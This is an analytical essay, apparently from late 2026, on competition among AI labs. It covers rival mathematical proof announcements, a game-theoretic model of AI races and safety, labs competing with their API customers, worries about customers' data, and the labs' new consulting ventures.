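| Exponential Time Hypothesis (both labs) | October 26, 2026 | Same day | None by late November |
| Riemann hypothesis (Anthropic) | November 20, 2026 | Apparently none by early December | None by late November |
| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic) | November 23, 2026 | 4 to 5 hours | None by late November |

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six hard problems. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of them, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, with official grading. Two days is too short to train a model, so Google must have had its own ready. In August, Google gave paying subscribers a faster version, but it reached only bronze standard. On November 28, Yicai reported that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had released a gold-medal-standard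 model that anyone could download.

OpenAI's 2026 run began with the unit distance problem, the mathematician Paul Erdős's question about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's model disproved his conjecture about the answer. Mowshowitz's *AI #170* reports that Alpöge then tried the problem on Anthropic's Mythos, which also solved it. Mythos sometimes found OpenAI's argument and sometimes a different one, which is hard to explain by copying. Anthropic evidently already had this ability but hadn't advertised it. Customers could buy a model of the same class as Mythos when Fable 5 came out on June 9.

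The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time a computer needs to solve 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations on October 26, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that the company's model found the core algorithm on October 16. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so outsiders could improve on the result once it was public.

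Four weeks later the labs competed again, when OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture. Both proofs show that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, can't be computed efficiently using only additions and multiplications. Zhang (2026), in *Two AI Companies Publish Proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the Same Day*, puts the gap between the two releases at about four hours, and WATTBA puts it at just over five. OpenAI dates its result to November 6, 17 days before the releases, so Anthropic's release probably prompted OpenAI to publish a proof it already had. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that Anthropic's version is slightly stronger.

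These response times measure how soon a rival chose to publish, so they are a poor guide to how far behind it was. In the VP ≠ VNP case, OpenAI may even have been first. The longest gap, the 73 days Alpöge and Buckmaster took to answer OpenAI with a stronger Navier–Stokes result, is the least clear because they had most of the method before OpenAI started. The two leading labs therefore look about level in mathematics. Two weeks without a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis is too short to count as a lead.

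Public demonstrations make the gap between labs and their customers look larger. On November 24, 77 days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Axios reported that the labs' unreleased models were still far ahead of anything on sale. But Aaronson reports that three computer scientists used GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale since mid-November, to solve a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, and credited the AI with the main ideas. Yicai reports that the Navier–Stokes model solved up to 48% of a selection of open problems, nearly three times the best result of the original GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could show how far GPT-6.2 Astra is from the Navier–Stokes model by running both on the same test.

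### Announcing a model before selling it

Demonstrations can also influence what customers buy before the new product is released. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied products that become more useful as more people adopt them. People who buy the old product make it more attractive to the next buyers, so a better product that arrives late may never catch on. An early announcement persuades some buyers to wait, which can tip the market towards the new product. This can leave people worse off overall, because earlier buyers are left with a product that nobody else is adopting.

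Suppose a company is about to sign a one-year contract for a rival's model, worth 10 a month to it after fees, when a lab announces a model that will be worth 15 a month. The contract is worth 120 in total. Going without a model for $m$ months and then using the new one is worth $15(12-m)$ over the same year, so waiting is better if $m<4$. A company that pays by the token doesn't have to choose, because it can use the rival's model now and switch later. Early announcements should therefore matter most for long contracts and for products that are hard to leave.

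OpenAI's response to Mythos Preview fits this pattern. A week after Anthropic offered that model to chosen partners, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-5.4 for vetted security professionals. OpenAI had adapted a model it already sold, so the speed of its response is weak evidence that it had matched Mythos Preview's abilities. But the announcement gave security teams a reason not to commit to Anthropic.

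Announcing a model before its release can hurt sales of a lab's existing products. In late October 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which topped a leading benchmark index but was not yet available to customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, thought this was poor marketing because Gemini 4 Argon had been on general sale for only two weeks, and the announcement gave potential buyers a reason to wait.

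### Whether knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability $c$ between 0 and some maximum $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c-s$ wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids a disaster (see also *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, 2021). If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity, or how much the teams hate to lose to each other.

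Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with one ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just under $s-\Delta$, which is then also its expected payoff. Letting the leader win gives it $(1-e)s$. The follower prefers to overtake if $es>\Delta$, so the most safety the leader can afford is

$$s=\min\left(1,\frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

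With $e=1$, the chance of disaster is 20% when the lead is 0.8 and 80% when the lead is 0.2. If two teams are equal, both cut safety to nothing.

Teams that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, are more careful. Cutting safety a little probably won't change who wins, so each team chooses a safety level of $\mu/(2e)$, up to a maximum of 1. A team that knows only its own capability chooses $c/(1+e)$. If every capability up to $\mu$ is equally likely, the average chance of disaster is as follows.

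| What the two teams know | $\mu=1$, $e=1$ | $\mu=2$, $e=1$ | $\mu=0.5$, $e=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that information increases the danger, and ignorance is safest in every column. But real labs already know what their own models can do, so a demonstration moves them from the second row to the third. That move can raise the risk, lower it or leave it unchanged.

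Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) reached a similar view in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, using a model in which the better performer is more likely, but not certain, to win. Revealing capabilities lowers the risk if competitors discover that they are far apart, and raises it if they discover that they are close. By this reasoning, the same-day refutations of October 2026 were more dangerous news than the Mythos announcement in April, which suggested that Anthropic was well ahead in hacking.

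People who learn that they are losing may behave less calmly than the model assumes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind pushed participants towards unsafe choices. In the more pessimistic model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the fear of coming second removes the value of waiting, and making the catastrophe bigger doesn't deter anyone from racing because it would hit every player whether or not they had raced.

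In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), competitors who can't monitor one another well end up in a war of attrition over who stops first. This suggests that a lab would reassure its rivals more by letting them verify that it has paused than by publishing another proof.

The events of September 2026 support only the original argument's claim that news about a competitor speeds up effort. OpenAI started work on the day it heard the rumors, but nothing in the published accounts indicates that it cut safety work to do so.

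### The Fields medallists' protest

Mathematicians objected to AI labs using their field to compete. On September 11, 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to companies using these problems as a benchmark, because mathematicians want understanding and a solution is only a proxy for it. They wrote that labs often rushed to announce results, leaving no time to isolate the new ideas or cite the earlier work behind them. More than 7,000 people signed within a week.

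Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the objections would become less convincing over time. He argued that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb.

OpenAI changed how it published, but didn't slow down. On October 6 it released hundreds of results at once, on the advice of a group that included Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who had declined to sign. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found the paper closest to her own work impossible to read without AI help. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) reports that for its October 26 results, OpenAI tried handing the work to outside experts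 it called "shepherds". This addresses part of the complaint about attribution and writing but does little about the race, since a lab that waits for a careful write-up may lose the credit to a faster one.

### What a proof reveals about commercial value

Buyers face a version of the medallists' problem, because a famous proof is only indirect evidence of a useful product. Wright (2026) points out in *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough* that the Navier–Stokes solution has no clear practical applications. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on it and said it didn't intend to accept the $1 million prize.

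Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. A lab can run thousands of agents on a problem, let nearly all of them fail, and have a computer confirm the one that succeeds. A law firm that received 10,000 draft arguments would have to pay people to find the good one. Williams raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding. GPT-6.2 Astra is a mild example of this gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, found it more intelligent than its predecessor but in many ways less useful, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work.

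Demonstrations outside mathematics can be much closer to a product. Security teams would pay for the flaws Mythos Preview found in widely used software, and a laboratory can test a protein design directly. Mathematical ability may be most valuable inside the AI lab itself. Williams notes that proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimization that makes AI models better, though nobody yet knows how much one helps with the other. If it helps a lot, a spectacular proof is a sign that the lab would gain more from keeping the model than from selling it.

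## When a lab enters its customers' markets

Which industries a lab can enter profitably depends largely on complementary assets, such as licences, private data and clients' trust.

### Which industries attract a lab

In 1986 the economist David Teece set out to explain why inventors often fail to profit from their inventions. One of his examples was EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner and then lost the market to firms such as General Electric, which already sold and serviced hospital equipment. In Teece's account, who profits depends on how easily others can copy the invention and who controls the complementary assets, such as sales and service networks, needed to bring it to market. If copying is easy and those assets are scarce, most of the profit goes to their owners.

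*Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, applies this account to AI. It distinguishes generic assets, which anyone can buy, from specialized ones, which have few substitutes. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, for example, still dominate the synthetic insulin market through their brands and distribution, although the formulation patents expired more than two decades ago. For AI models, the chapter lists six important assets: computing power, the systems that serve a model to customers, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and user feedback that improves the model. It forecast that a few large companies would control these assets and that newcomers would mostly build applications on those companies' models.

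The reasoning behind that forecast also helps predict which industries the model makers will enter. Since rivals usually match a leading model within months, a lab that enters an industry can expect to keep its profits only if the industry needs little besides a model, or if the lab acquires the other assets before its lead runs out. A bank has records of years of lending decisions that a lab can't buy elsewhere, and a drug company has laboratories and experience with clinical trials. A lab that brings only a model to these industries will probably have to share the profit with the companies that have these assets.

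Programming is close to the opposite case. Nobody needs a licence to sell a coding tool, and customers can download one in minutes. Labs have plenty of public code to train on. They can often test automatically whether a program works, and their own engineers can judge what the tests don't cover. Unsurprisingly, labs entered this market first.

### From supplier to competitor

Anthropic supplied the makers of coding tools before it competed with them. Sacra's *Anthropic's Claude Code vs Cursor* reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from its API by March 2025, and that Claude was the default model in the startup-made tools Cursor, Windsurf and Bolt.new. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. It earned a higher margin than API access and let Anthropic see directly how programmers used its model. OpenAI did something similar with Codex.

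By February 2026, Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year. *The Inference Bottleneck* puts Claude Code's share of the market for AI programming tools at 54%, though that figure comes from industry reports that cite Anthropic.

A lab with its own tool can put a new model in it before competing tools get access. In September 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for programming, in its Codex products about a week before developers could get it through the API. A week is too short to harm competing tools much, but it gave programmers who like to try new models immediately a reason to use Codex.

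### Windsurf and Cursor

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude, after reports that OpenAI was buying the startup for $3 billion, a deal that later fell through. DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude* quotes Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complaining of less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf's users could still reach Claude 4 with their own API keys.

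*AI Neutrality* (2026), a proposal from Vanderbilt University, notes that Anthropic also had a motive to give Windsurf the lowest priority, because Claude Code competed with it. Anthropic surely had that motive, but it doesn't explain the timing, because Cursor competed with Claude Code just as directly and kept its access. The most likely reason is the one Kaplan gave first, that Anthropic didn't want to supply OpenAI. Both explanations are commercial, and Anthropic didn't claim that safety was a factor.

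Cursor later became part of a lab too. In April 2026 SpaceX, the maker of Grok, announced that it had the right either to buy Cursor or to pay it $10 billion to work together, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reported a binding all-stock deal in June, days after SpaceX went public. The sale closed in August. Cursor (2026) announced that it would gain access to SpaceX's chips, and described Grok 4.6, released that week, as an early look at what the two could build together. By early December, SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build.

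SpaceX had a model and plenty of chips, and it paid $60 billion for what Teece calls complementary assets: users, a popular product and a record of how programmers work. Anthropic built those things itself. The price suggests they are expensive even in programming, where a lab needs less help than in most industries.

IDC (2026), a market research firm, reports that after the sale OpenAI decided to withdraw its models from the selection that Cursor manages for its users, while Anthropic kept Claude there. IDC suggests that the computing power Anthropic rents from SpaceX may have influenced its decision. According to PitchBook (2026), either side can end that rental contract with 90 days' notice, and an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic an estimated $3–5 billion. Offending SpaceX could therefore seriously harm Anthropic, a risk it did not face with Windsurf. But Anthropic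 also keeps a large sales channel by staying, so the rental contract may not have been decisive.

### When a supplier serves its rivals worse

Everyone notices when a lab cuts off a customer. A lab can also give competitors slower answers, lower usage limits or fewer features, which outsiders would find much harder to detect. *The Inference Bottleneck*, an April 2026 working paper by the economist Gaston Besanson, models when this pays. One lab sells access to several equally good developers and also sells an application of its own. It chooses the quality of service, $q$, that each developer gets from the model. The quality that users experience is

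$$Q=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)e,$$

where $e$ is the developer's own work on the application and $\alpha$ is the share of quality that comes from the model.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | How much of an application's quality depends on the model's service |
| $m$ | The lab's profit margin on each user of its own application |
| $S$ | The market share of the lab's application |
| $s$ | The market share of each rival application |
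| $q$ | The quality of service the lab gives a rival |
| $p$ | The fee a rival developer pays for access |
| $\rho$ | The probability that a rival developer enters the market and buys access |
| $\eta$ | The percentage change in $\rho$ when $q$ changes by 1% |

The lab gives its own application better service than its rivals get when

$$\alpha\,m\,S\,[(1-S)+s]>\frac{p\,\rho\,\eta}{q}.$$

The left side is what the lab gains from a gap in service. The lab earns $\alpha m S(1-S)$ from the users it wins by slightly improving its own application, and $\alpha m S s$ from the users it picks up by making a rival's application slightly worse. The right side is the API revenue the lab loses because poor service drives some developers away. The gap therefore widens when applications depend heavily on the model or when the lab's own application is very profitable, and narrows when access is expensive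 or developers leave easily. Because rivals are usually small, most of the left side comes from the lab improving its own product, which few people would call sabotage.

Besanson assigned values to these variables for several companies, using both public data and judgment. On a scale from 0 to 1, he reports a gap of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. He gives no figure for Anthropic's coding business, but recommends watching it.

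He writes that readers can reproduce these figures from the formula, but it doesn't give his Google figure of 0.27. The gap equals the left side minus the right side, divided by a cost parameter that he sets to 1. With his values for Google ($\alpha=0.80$, $m=0.40$ and 20 rivals), the left side can't exceed 0.084, whatever the market shares. His values for the API side make the right side at least 0.19, and with those values the lab has no reason to discriminate. The model is useful for showing which conditions encourage discrimination, but we shouldn't rely on its estimates of how much there is.

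The model also leaves out the API fees a lab loses when a rival loses users, a cost that matters for AI. It assumes that a rival developer pays a fixed fee however many users it has, whereas an API customer pays for each token. Suppose a lab makes $12 a month from API fees on each user of a rival coding tool, and $15 a month on each user of its own. If it slows the rival's service and ten users leave, it loses $120 a month. It comes out ahead only if at least nine of them switch to its own tool, and in a market with several good tools, some will choose another company's. The same effect made a charge per contract so attractive in the licensing example.

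In an extension that Besanson calls "open early, closed late", the lab's incentives change over time. It treats developers well while they are choosing a supplier and worse once switching has become expensive. It can then degrade their service until they are almost ready to leave. Developers who foresee this may never build on the lab's model.

Besanson found no public evidence, as of April 2026, that Anthropic gave Claude Code preferential treatment. Developers had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 got worse shortly before its successor came out, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to Mythos. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. An ordinary capacity shortage would have looked the same to outsiders. To settle such questions, Besanson proposes that auditors send identical requests through a lab's own product and its API at the same time of day for months. Some differences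 would not be evidence of preferential treatment, because a lab's product may have its own instructions, search tools and stored answers.

### Restricted models

*The Inference Bottleneck* also covers a lab that denies most customers its best model, as Anthropic did under Project Glasswing. The capability gap $\tau$ is how far the best public model scores below the restricted one, as a fraction of the restricted model's score. If the restricted model scores 100 on a test and the public one scores 70, $\tau$ is 0.3. The variable $\kappa$ is the share of paying customers without access to the restricted model. The lab's gain from holding rivals back rises with either $\tau$ or $\kappa$, provided the other is above zero.

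For Mythos Preview, Besanson puts $\tau$ between 0.25 and 0.40 in cybersecurity and $\kappa$ at 0.95. Their product is 0.24 to 0.38, above the 0.2 at which he thinks a regulator should look more closely. But a $\kappa$ of 0.95 doesn't fit his own count of about 12 partners. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, so 0.95 would mean that about 15,000 of them had the model. Correcting $\kappa$ would barely change the product, since $\kappa$ can't exceed 1.

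More importantly, $\kappa$ counts every paying customer equally. Withholding Mythos Preview from Cursor might help Anthropic's position in coding tools, but withholding it from a bakery does not. The proof also assumes that the lab's own application uses the restricted model, but the version of Claude Code that ordinary customers had that spring did not. The conditions for holding rivals back were therefore less favorable than they appear from the two numbers.

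Besanson treats safety as a separate question. A restriction that profits the lab can still benefit the public if it prevents enough damage. He would presume a restriction legitimate if the lab publishes its reasons, admits competitors with a comparable need for the model, and says what must happen before general release. He judges that Project Glasswing met all three conditions.

### What holds a lab back

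The risk of losing API revenue is the most direct restraint on a lab entering its customers' markets, and some labs have more to lose than others. In early 2026, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses and API customers, while about two thirds of OpenAI's came from ChatGPT subscriptions. OpenAI could therefore withdraw from Cursor with less risk to its overall revenue, which may help explain why it left and Anthropic stayed.

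Customers can also switch between AI models, and Besanson accepts that his single-supplier model is a poor fit for companies with good routing software. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to Ramp's data. It is hard for a lab to exploit a lead that changes hands like this. Microsoft could have steered the users of its 450 million paid Microsoft 365 seats towards OpenAI's models, but it let Copilot users choose Claude in March 2026, after Copilot's share of paying AI users had fallen from 18.8% to 11.5% in six months.

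Switching models still takes work. A developer learns how a particular model fails, which instructions it follows best and how to test its answers, and some of this knowledge is useless with another model. A lab therefore has more room to worsen its service to a developer that has spent two years building on its model than to one that started last month.

### Customers' fear of handing over data

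When a lab enters an industry, it often lacks the data it needs, and the companies that own that data are also its customers. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI want data from finance, biotech and energy companies to improve their models in those fields, but many companies don't trust them with it. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026), a major US financial services firm, a large US utility and a business software company have turned down such requests. Companies fear that sharing their data would help train a future competitor. The labs are looking for ways to get industry expertise without the companies' data.

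Some companies also worry that labs might learn from their intellectual property through ordinary use of the models. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* reported that large firms doing sensitive work were demanding new guarantees, or reducing or ending their use of the labs' models, for this reason.

Anthropic had a safety reason for keeping customers' data. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that criminals sometimes steal a company's login details and use its account for attacks, which are hard to spot without monitoring traffic. But Mowshowitz lists Claude Fable's data retention problems among the causes of Anthropic's slow third quarter, and notes that the company discussed them in its share filing.

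Anthropic responded by working with more than 100 customers to develop a way to check for misuse while storing the data in cloud systems that the customer controls. It announced this on September 1 and planned to phase it in from later that fall. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention. Anthropic apparently accepted less monitoring for a while to keep these customers, so commercial pressure worked against a safeguard.

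Customers can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on their own computers. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that more companies are considering this, even as the two labs compete with promises not to keep customers' data.

Customers can't easily check what a lab does with their data, so even a lab that keeps its promises loses business because some customers don't trust it. Their distrust probably grows with every industry the lab enters. If Anthropic opened a bank, it would have to account for other banks buying less from it, and perhaps also insurers that expected it to enter their industry next.

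### Whether users gain when labs own applications

Users can also benefit when a lab owns the application. Suppose the number of people who buy a coding tool is 100 minus its price. The model costs the lab 20 per user to run, the tool maker has no other costs, and only one lab can supply the model. The lab earns the most by charging the tool maker 60 per user. The tool maker then charges users 80, and 20 people buy. The lab earns 800 and the tool maker 400. If the lab owns the tool, it charges users 60, 40 people buy, and it earns 1,600. Users pay less and total profit rises because only one company adds a markup instead of two. Economists call the problem of two markups double marginalization.

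*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weighs this benefit against a loss of choice. Its economic model covers two periods. In the first, a developer adapts an established lab's model for its own users and learns how to adapt that model more cheaply. In the second, a competing model appears and the developer can switch to it. If the established lab owns the developer, it charges the developer no fee, so the developer's application improves faster. But the developer can't switch, even when the competing model would be cheaper to adapt.

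The benefit outweighs the loss when experience with one model greatly lowers the cost of improving the application on that model. Joint ownership then raises profits, consumers' gains and total welfare. When experience lowers that cost only slightly, joint ownership can reduce all three.

Cursor worked with several labs' models, which suggests that much of its expertise carried over from one to another. If so, the loss of choice should matter more in coding tools. Cursor's users did lose some choice after the sale, when OpenAI withdrew its models because a competitor now owned the tool. The model of Xu and colleagues doesn't include this drawback of integration.

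### Neutrality rules and competition law

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue for regulation in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, an article for the Brookings Institution. They compare AI models to railroads and telephone networks, whose owners had to serve everyone on equal terms. They don't object to labs building applications, but they would forbid labs from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality, cutting off customers for competing with them, or using customers' data to build copies of those customers' products. Their main example is Windsurf, and they also cite earlier cases of internet providers slowing competing video services and Google demoting competitors in its search results.

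*The Inference Bottleneck* proposes similar rules and adds duties for restricted models. It would allow small differences in service, because a lab that earned nothing extra from owning applications might invest less in computing power.

The efficiency argument against such rules is that equal treatment could preserve the double markup. A lab that owns a coding tool and charges itself 60 for the model is only moving money between its own accounts, so it can still sell the tool for 60. A rival that pays 60 for the model and matches that price has nothing left to cover its other costs. To keep the rival in business, a regulator would also have to control the price of the lab's tool, and might push it back up towards 80.

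Xu and colleagues studied another rule, which would force a lab to disclose everything that helps developers adapt its model. A lab may charge a low fee at first because it expects developers to stay. If full disclosure makes leaving easy, the lab may give up on keeping them and raise its fee immediately. Developers then invest less, and welfare can fall. The harm can disappear if developers' experience is also useful with other models.

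A neutrality rule could similarly encourage a lab to withhold its best model. If the lab can't use a model in its own products without also selling it to competitors, it may do neither and keep the model for research. A strict ban on cutting off competitors would also have required Anthropic to keep supplying Windsurf under OpenAI's ownership, despite the risk of copying. The Windsurf case therefore seems to support a general rule less than Ramzanali and Wheeler suggest. Evidence that a lab had secretly slowed a competitor's service would support one much more strongly.

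Azoulay and colleagues favor a lighter approach. They suggest standards that would let an application work with several companies' models, so developers could more easily leave a lab that treated them badly.

As of May 2026, neutrality rules for AI models were still proposals in the United States. Existing antitrust law offers developers limited help because American courts rarely force a company to deal with a competitor, a position the Supreme Court restated in *Verizon v. Trinko* in 2004. The European Union's Digital Markets Act is more suitable because it bars the largest online platforms from favoring their own products and from discriminating in access. But Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission had recently decided not to extend the act to generative AI services.

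## Consulting and legal services

Many companies buy access to a model and then struggle to get much work out of it. In May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each set up a company to help clients with this problem, as consultancies were already doing. Anthropic also expanded its tools for lawyers that month, and by October Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had legal products too. Consultancies and makers of legal software were already buying the labs' models, so in both fields the labs now compete with some of their customers.

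### Two companies that put models to work

Anthropic announced a company on May 4 with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company a week later.

| | Ode with Anthropic | OpenAI Deployment Company |
|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | About $1.5 billion | More than $4 billion |
| Control | Standalone company | OpenAI owns a majority |
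| Largest backers | Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman | TPG, Advent, Bain Capital, Brookfield |
| First customers | Companies its investors own, and other mid-sized firms | Long-standing OpenAI customers |
| Firms it has agreed to buy | Fractional AI | Tomoro, Northslope |
| Engineers in summer 2026 | About 160 | Hundreds |

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and OpenAI establish joint ventures on Wall Street* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman each planned to invest $300 million, and Goldman Sachs $150 million. Anthropic would supply about a fifth of the money, but its ownership share could be larger because it also contributes engineers. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its launch announcement that it owns a majority of the Deployment Company and controls it.

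The investors bring customers as well as money. GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and one of Anthropic's partners in the venture, said the first customers would include companies the investors already own. OpenAI's partners back more than 2,000 businesses. An investment firm can encourage the companies it owns to hire a consultancy it part-owns, so early contracts will be weak evidence of what independent customers want.

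Anthropic's company took the name Ode in July. Hellman & Friedman (2026) announced that Ode was built on Fractional AI, a services firm acquired in May, and that Fractional AI's two founders now run Ode. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Frontier Labs’ FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* that by late August Ode had about 160 engineers and planned to sell far beyond the companies its investors own.

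OpenAI's company began by buying Tomoro, which had about 150 engineers and specialists and had worked for Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. In July it agreed to buy Northslope, a firm started by former employees of the data company Palantir (Axios, *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*, 2026). Even after that, it was still choosing its first customers and planned to borrow engineers from OpenAI, according to Zhao's *After Microsoft, OpenAI Sets Up an "FDE Company"*, an article for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn based on Wall Street Journal reporting. Neither company appears to have published revenue figures by early December, and their visible progress so far is in hiring and acquisitions.

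### How a placed engineer earns money for a lab

The people who do this work are called forward deployed engineers, a role Palantir made common. Until 2016, Palantir had more of them than ordinary software engineers, according to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025).

The Deployment Company begins an engagement with a short study of where AI would be most valuable to the client. Its engineers and the client's managers then choose a few tasks to start with. The engineers connect a model to the client's data and software, test the result, and put it into daily use. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a group of medical practices where clinicians spend hours a day on notes, billing codes and insurers' approvals. Engineers would work with the clinicians to build tools into the software they already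 use.

The experience of the Spanish bank BBVA shows what an experienced engineer can add. Its staff had spent months on a tool for analyzing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer proposed a different design, in which some AI agents check the work of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. The bank already had access to the model but did not know how to use it. However, BBVA is a founding partner of the Deployment Company, so it has an interest in telling this story.

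The client pays for the engineers' work once and for the model every time it runs. Suppose 500 clinicians each see 20 patients a day, and the system reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each visit. At Claude Fable 5's launch prices, this costs 15 cents a visit, or $375,000 over 250 working days. If three engineers take six months to build the system and each costs $300,000 a year, their time costs $450,000. The first year's revenue from the model wouldn't cover that, even before the lab's computing costs. The services company has to charge for the engineers' work, keep the client for several years, or reuse what it built at the next group of practices.

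Reuse depends on what the engineers learn. Orosz describes engineers in this role as alternating between customers' teams and the company's own product teams, so an engineer who sees a model fail at a hospital can help fix the product. OpenAI expects to "generalize the most effective solution patterns" across clients, and GIC said Ode's engineers would work closely with Anthropic's research and product teams. A lab can learn which tasks a model fails at, and which checks a bank or hospital requires, without training on the client's data. But clients who already fear supplying a future competitor may not find this very reassuring.

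The labs also have a commercial reason to do this work now. Axios notes that as the leading models become more alike, a lab has more trouble winning customers on performance alone. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar on software. But services take a lot of people, so a dollar of consulting revenue usually leaves less profit than a dollar of software revenue.

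Better models could also shrink the consulting business. In September, OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra as able to work in the programs people already use, "without extensive preparation or engineering work." If that proves true for most companies, fewer of them will need engineers on site. Companies with more difficult requirements, such as a bank that must explain each decision to a regulator, will probably still need them.

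### Consultancies as partners and rivals

Established consultancies have mostly responded by partnering with the AI labs. McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company (separate from Bain Capital) invested in the Deployment Company. OpenAI is also spending $150 million on a network of partners that includes Boston Consulting Group, Bain and Accenture. *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner, 2026) reports that IBM agreed in August to have its consultants install OpenAI's models, with help from engineers OpenAI had trained.

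Anthropic has Accenture, Deloitte, PwC and similar firms lead the work for the largest companies, while Ode serves mid-sized ones such as community banks and regional health systems, which often can't build AI systems themselves. This arrangement protects Anthropic's partnerships with the consulting firms only while Ode stays small. Lichtenberg describes Ode as a direct competitor to the largest consulting firms. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that both ventures look much like consultancies and may try to hire from companies like Accenture.

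McKinsey's investment in the Deployment Company makes sense even if the company takes work from consultancies, because McKinsey would get a share of the profit. The investment also gives McKinsey a close look at how OpenAI's engineers work. Consultancies can also recommend another lab's model. Accenture and Bain both work with OpenAI, and Accenture also works with Anthropic.

A lab that owns part of a services company can profit from withholding its best model from other consultancies if enough of their projects move to that company. Suppose a project brings $10 million in profit to the firm that runs it and $2 million to the lab whose model it uses. If Anthropic owns a fifth of Ode and refuses other consultancies its best model, it gains $2 million on each project that moves to Ode and loses $2 million on each one that goes to another lab's model or never happens. Withholding the model is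 profitable only if more than half of the projects move to Ode. For a lab that owns 51% of its services company, the gain per project is $5.1 million, and the threshold falls to about 28%.

Ode couldn't take on nearly that share. OpenAI's teams typically have one to five engineers, according to Zhao, and in teams of that size, 160 engineers can serve 32 to 160 clients at once. Anthropic writes that its consulting partners have millions of practitioners. For now, consulting gives labs a reason to release their models widely, because most of the people who can install them work for other companies.

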